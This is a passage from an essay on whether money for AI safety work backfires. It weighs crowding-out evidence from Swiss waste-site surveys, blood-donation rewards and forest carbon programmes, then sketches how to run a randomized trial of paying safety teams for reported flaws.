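Clarity is how much a good act reveals about a person's concern. The number d measures how much people's taste for money varies relative to how much their concern varies. The table uses a concern of 4, a taste for money of 1, an interest in reputation of 15 and a d of 0.2, all in the model's units.

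| Reward | From concern | From money | From reputation | Average contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0 | 15 | 19 |
| 5 | 4 | 5 | 7.5 | 16.5 |
| 15 | 4 | 15 | 1.5 | 20.5 |

The reward of 5 halves the reputational motive and adds too little money to make up for the loss. The reward of 15 removes nearly all of that motive but is large enough to outweigh the loss. If people cared half as much about reputation, contributions would rise with every increase in the reward.

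A reward can also change who contributes. In the model, it attracts people who like money and may drive away some of the most public-spirited contributors. A fund could therefore receive more reports while losing some of its most conscientious reporters.

If people mind looking greedy, payments close to their loss are riskier. As long as the evaluator gets back less than the $1 million she lost, her report still shows that she was willing to give up money, but if she gets back more, it could look like a way to make money. If people differ much more in their love of money than in their concern, the model implies that raising a payment from just below full compensation to just above it can reduce the number who come forward.

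Bénabou and Tirole find a similar problem with public praise. If some people care much more about their image than others, a medal makes observers suspect that the winner acted to get it.

### A waste site and a blood test

In the early 1990s, before a Swiss referendum on where to put nuclear waste, Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee went door to door asking people whether they would accept a waste site in their community. Marginal Revolution's *When are people OK with nuclear waste?* (2013) reports that half said yes, although people generally thought a site could be dangerous and would lower the value of their homes. Solving for Pattern's *Crowding-out* (2013) reports that when the researchers offered compensation, acceptance fell from 50.8% to 24.6% in a survey of 305 residents, and from 41.0% to 27.4% in another of 206. It adds that the size of the offer made no difference.

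The residents were only answering a survey question. They didn't have to live beside the waste as a result of saying yes, and they received no money. Agreeing was an easy way to look public-spirited, so the survey may exaggerate how many people would have accepted a real site unpaid.

In *Crowding Out in Blood Donation*, Mellström and Johannesson invited 262 students in Gothenburg who weren't current donors to take the health examination that Sweden requires before someone can give blood. They offered one group nothing, another about $7, and a third the choice of taking the $7 or giving it to a children's cancer charity. The shares who agreed were 43%, 33% and 44%, differences small enough to be due to chance.

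Among women, however, the share who agreed to an examination fell from 52% without payment to 30% with it, and was 53% when they could give the money away. Men's answers barely changed. Bénabou and Tirole suggest that women may care more about being seen as compassionate, which would fit their model. But Mellström and Johannesson hadn't planned to compare men and women, and with about fifty women in each group, the drop amounts to roughly eleven people. The students also knew that the study was about blood donation, and it measured whether they agreed to an examination, not whether they gave blood.

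### What happened when blood banks offered rewards

Nicola Lacetera, Mario Macis and Robert Slonim reviewed studies of real donors in the journal *Science* in 2013. Of 19 rewards, ranging from T-shirts and $5 gift cards to a paid day off work, 18 increased donations, as Macis explains in a post for the World Bank. The exception was a free cholesterol test, which people in earlier surveys had said they would like. More valuable rewards had larger effects. For the 15 rewards with data on blood safety, the researchers found no effect on it, according to Freakonomics' *Is Paying for Blood a Good Idea After All?*

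Macis gives several reasons why these results differ from the earlier ones. The donors were actually giving blood rather than answering hypothetical questions, and they didn't know that researchers were watching, so they may have worried less about their image. Blood banks also presented the rewards as gifts. They usually gave them to everyone who came, including people who were ineligible to donate, so nobody had to lie about their health to get one.

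*Money and Blood Donation* (2013) quotes the reviewers' caution that blood banks had offered the rewards only once or occasionally, so the studies can't show what happens when people come to expect them every time. The reviewers also noted that most of the evidence came from rich countries. *The Effects of Information, Social and Economic Incentives*, a study in Argentina by Iajya, Lacetera and colleagues, found that the more valuable economic rewards brought in extra donations, but less valuable ones, information and social incentives did not.

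*Rewarding Altruism*, by Lacetera, Macis and Slonim, describes a trial of rewards for blood donation involving nearly 100,000 people. Rewards increased donations and led donors to bring others along. But some people moved to the drives that offered rewards, and donations dipped briefly after the offer ended. A blood bank that counted only the donors at its own rewarded drives would have overestimated the benefit. A safety institute could likewise overestimate the benefit of a bonus if it counted hires who would otherwise have done similar work at another institute.

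The field trials are better evidence on blood donation than the Swedish experiment because they were far larger and measured actual donations. People who are deciding for the first time and know that others are watching might still respond differently.

### Which parts of AI safety work are similar

Most safety research is an ordinary job, and few people see a salary as a sign of greed. Bénabou and Tirole themselves note that there is plenty of evidence that incentives are effective in workplaces. Higher pay is unlikely to make safety researchers less willing to do the work.

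A public warning is more like the Swiss case, because it is a moral decision that a person may make only once, in front of everyone she works with. But the Swiss residents lost nothing by saying yes, while the evaluator loses most of her savings. Many people who would like to report a flaw can't afford to, and compensation removes that obstacle. The studies of whistleblower awards also suggest that money brings in more reports.

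The greater danger may be that people take paid warnings less seriously. Coxon was more believable because he had left his equity behind. If he had collected $5 million for resigning, his critics could easily have said he did it for the money. Repaying someone's legal costs should do little damage to their credibility, since nobody profits from it. A fund could also let people direct an award to charity. In Gothenburg, about three-quarters of those who agreed to the examination and had that option chose charity.

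Rewarding people for turning up, as is done with donors, would also suit outside testers. If a fund pays them for completing a test, whatever they find, the payment gives them no reason to exaggerate a flaw or hide that they found none. The fund would still need to check that they had tested properly.

Payment can damage a company's reputation too. In the earlier calculation, the delay won the company $6 million in new contracts because customers saw it as careful. If a fund had offered it $4 million to delay, and those customers had concluded that it delayed for the money, accepting would have left it $2 million worse off than delaying unpaid. A payment that nobody expected would do less harm because it couldn't have been the motive, but it wouldn't have encouraged the delay either.

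None of these studies involved AI developers or their staff. They are a reason to design payments carefully, but weak evidence that paying for safety generally backfires.

### Paying landowners to keep their trees

Even when payments discourage nobody, they can still go to people who would have behaved the same way without them. Conservation programmes also have this problem, and they are close to the AI case because they pay people to give up something profitable that harms others.

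Jayachandran, de Laat and colleagues (2017), in *Cash for carbon*, tested such payments in western Uganda. They randomly assigned the programme to 60 of 121 villages. For two years, forest owners there could earn about $28 a year for each hectare they left standing. Owners had to enrol all their primary forest, and monitors made spot checks for fresh clearing. The researchers measured the result with satellite images sharp enough to show individual trees.

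Tree cover fell by 4.2% in the villages with the programme and by 9.1% in the others, so the payments prevented about half of the loss. The researchers measured whole villages, so these figures include any cutting that owners moved from their enrolled forest to other land in the village, including a neighbour's. They found no sign that cutting had moved to nearby forest reserves or to the villages without the programme.

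Only 32% of the owners invited to join did so, and without payment they would have been no less likely to cut trees than the rest. Jayachandran and colleagues calculated that the programme would have saved no forest if the same number had joined but all were the owners who would have cut the least anyway. Its records would still have shown hundreds of hectares under contract and nearly everyone complying.

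An AI fund would face this danger if careful developers signed up first. They already do most of what the fund would require, so they could join with few changes, while a careless developer would have to change its plans.

Delaying carbon emissions produced benefits worth about 2.4 times the programme's costs, assuming that owners cut trees faster after the payments ended until they had caught up. The benefits would have been only 0.8 times the costs if owners had caught up immediately, and 14.8 times if they had gone back to their normal rate. The programme cost 46 cents per tonne of carbon dioxide delayed, and more than half of that went on monitoring and administration. Checking an AI company's claims could also cost more than people expect.

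### Forest credits that promised too much

Many other forest projects raise money by selling carbon credits to companies that want to offset their emissions. A project forecasts how much forest would disappear without it and earns credits for the difference between that forecast and the actual loss. If it forecasts a loss of 1,000 hectares and 200 disappear, it gets credit for saving 800. But if only 300 would have disappeared without the project, it saved 100.

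In *Action needed to make carbon offsets from tropical forest conservation work*, West, Wunder and colleagues (2023) checked such forecasts in six countries. For each site, they combined unprotected areas with a similar history of forest loss, then compared later loss in those areas with loss at the site. Only 6 of 26 sites showed some evidence of extra protection. The 18 projects with enough public data were expected to generate 89 million credits by 2020, but only about 6% of those credits probably represented real reductions.

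West and colleagues suggest that some projects misjudged future threats, that baselines fixed for ten years went out of date, and that some sellers may have inflated their baselines to earn more.

In *Serious errors impair an assessment of forest carbon projects*, Mitchard, Carstairs and colleagues (2023) called for the assessment to be retracted or heavily revised. They objected to its satellite data and argued that 24 of its 30 comparisons failed standard tests. In one case, three of the four areas used to represent a dense Congolese rainforest were mostly savanna. They also reported two calculation errors, but correcting those would raise the share of real credits only from 6.1% to 9.8%. Several of them worked for a forest-mapping company, and one belonged to an advisory group at Verra, which certifies the projects. These ties are a reason to check their arguments carefully, though some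 of the problems they found look genuine.

Later work supports the main finding but is more favourable to the projects. In *Learning lessons from over-crediting to ensure additionality in forest carbon credits*, Swinfield, Williams and colleagues (2026) combined six evaluations of 44 projects. They estimated that 36 of the projects reduced forest loss, but that the 44 together claimed 10.7 times as much protection as the evidence supported. Without the nine largest issuers of credits, the figure was about 4. West was a co-author, but the evaluations came from several different groups.

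A likely explanation for the gap is that projects compared themselves with forests in greater danger. One reference area in Peru was on average 13.8 hours' travel from healthcare, a rough measure of remoteness, while the project was 25.5 hours away, so loggers and farmers could reach the reference area more easily. Projects could also choose among approved forecasting methods, and both they and the certifiers earned more when a method produced more credits. Satellite data didn't explain the gap, because the independent maps showed at least as much forest loss inside the projects as the projects' own maps did.

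An AI fund could likewise improve behaviour and still pay far too much. If it paid companies a dollar for each dollar of harm they claimed to have prevented, and they exaggerated as much as the forest projects did, it would spend $107 million to prevent $10 million of harm.

### How to test an AI scheme

A test of whether payment buys extra safety needs an outcome that happens often enough to count. Suppose sixty safety teams at several companies agree to take part in a trial, and a fund randomly chooses thirty of them to be offered $10,000 for each serious flaw they report. Auditors then plant ten known flaws in a test copy of each team's model. If unpaid teams report five of them on average and paid teams report seven, the fund spends $70,000 on each paid team and gets two extra reports, at $35,000 each. Dividing the $70,000 by all seven reports would give only $10,000 each, which understates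 the cost of an extra report because the paid teams would have reported about five flaws without the offer.

Before drawing lots, the fund should publish what it will measure, how it will calculate the baseline and what result would count as failure. That would make it hard to search through many outcomes afterwards and report only the one that improved. J-PAL's *Testing the Effectiveness of Payments for Ecosystem Services* lists the Uganda trial's entry in a public registry of experiments, and an AI trial could be registered too.

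The fund should publish in advance a rule for calculating the baseline, not a forecast of it. If it predicts that unpaid teams will report five flaws, and better software then helps every team find eight, it will wrongly credit its payments with the three extra flaws. If it commits to using the number that unpaid teams actually report, the baseline will account for the better software. Swinfield and colleagues recommend the same approach for forests, issuing credits only after measuring what happened in comparable unprotected areas.

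The fund should choose by lot which teams, rather than which individuals, are offered payment, because colleagues who sit together share what they find. A paid evaluator might also persuade an unpaid friend to let her file the report. If only twelve of the thirty teams offered payment accept, the fund must still compare all thirty with the teams that received no offer. The twelve may already have been reporting the most, in which case comparing them alone would make the offer look more effective than it was.

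A third group of teams could earn the same money for a charity of their choice, as in the Gothenburg study. If these teams report more flaws than the teams paid in cash, the cash is probably damaging motives. If they report fewer, people want the money more than they mind being seen to take it.

Drawing lots is a fair way to assign a new bonus that nobody is owed, but it would be wrong to decide that way whether to repay the evaluator the $1 million she lost in retaliation. Her claim to that money wouldn't be weaker if a trial found that payment led to no extra reports.

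The fund should choose the auditors, but their fees shouldn't depend on how many claims they approve. They should check paid and unpaid teams equally often, since people may work more carefully when they expect an inspection. They should also continue after the payments stop, because a paid safety team might simply bring forward tests it had planned for the following year. The blood donors similarly gave less for a while once their rewards ended.

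### Risks created for the money

If people can earn money by removing a danger, some may create one. Factories have done this with waste gases, and forest schemes could be gamed in less obvious ways. Swinfield and colleagues warn that governments might allow more clearing just before they join a scheme. West and colleagues warn that someone could deliberately damage the comparison areas to make a project look better.

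An AI developer could cut its safety testing in the fund's baseline year, or its staff could leave easy flaws in place to report later. The fund can make the first harder by using records from before it announced the scheme. It can check for the second by hiring outsiders to count the genuine flaws in early versions of both groups' models. If paid teams report 50% more genuine flaws but their early models also contain 50% more, the payments may only have increased the number of flaws. Planted flaws also help, because the auditors control how many there are.

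It is harder to tell whether a company built a dangerous model to be paid for holding it back. Companies train powerful models for many reasons, and a safety payment would rarely be the main one. A fund could still refuse to pay for delaying any model whose training began after it announced the scheme, but it could then no longer use payments for delay to influence new models.

### Few developers and rare disasters

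A fund could test payments on sixty safety teams more easily than on sixty leading developers. Suppose a government chooses three of the six companies that signed the White House Accord by lot and pays them, and all three end up safer than all three of the others. There are 20 ways to choose three companies out of six, so even if the payments did nothing, this would happen by chance one time in 20. No other ranking would be clearer evidence that the payments worked, and the evidence would be much weaker if even one unpaid company did better than a paid one.

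The government could instead start paying all six companies at different times, in random order, and compare each company before and after its payments begin. There are 720 possible orders, so chance is less likely to produce a convincing pattern. But the companies' models would change a lot between the first payment and the last, and a company that knew it would be paid later might postpone safety work until then.

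The companies also affect one another. The Ugandan villages sold timber and charcoal into a national market that was too large for the programme to disturb much. But if a leading AI company delays a model, its rivals may slow down too, in which case comparing paid with unpaid companies will understate the benefit. Or they may cut corners to take the lead, and the paid companies will then look better partly because the payments made the others worse.

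Even a much larger industry would have too few releases to test whether payments prevent catastrophes. Suppose each release of a new model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster, and payments halve that risk. After 100 paid and 100 unpaid releases, there is an 86% chance that neither group has had a disaster. It would take about 10,000 unpaid releases to see ten disasters, and nobody would continue the trial after the first one.

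Researchers have to use measures such as how many planted flaws people report. These can show whether payments make people report more, but not whether the additional reports make a catastrophe less likely, because auditors can plant only the kinds of flaw they already know about.
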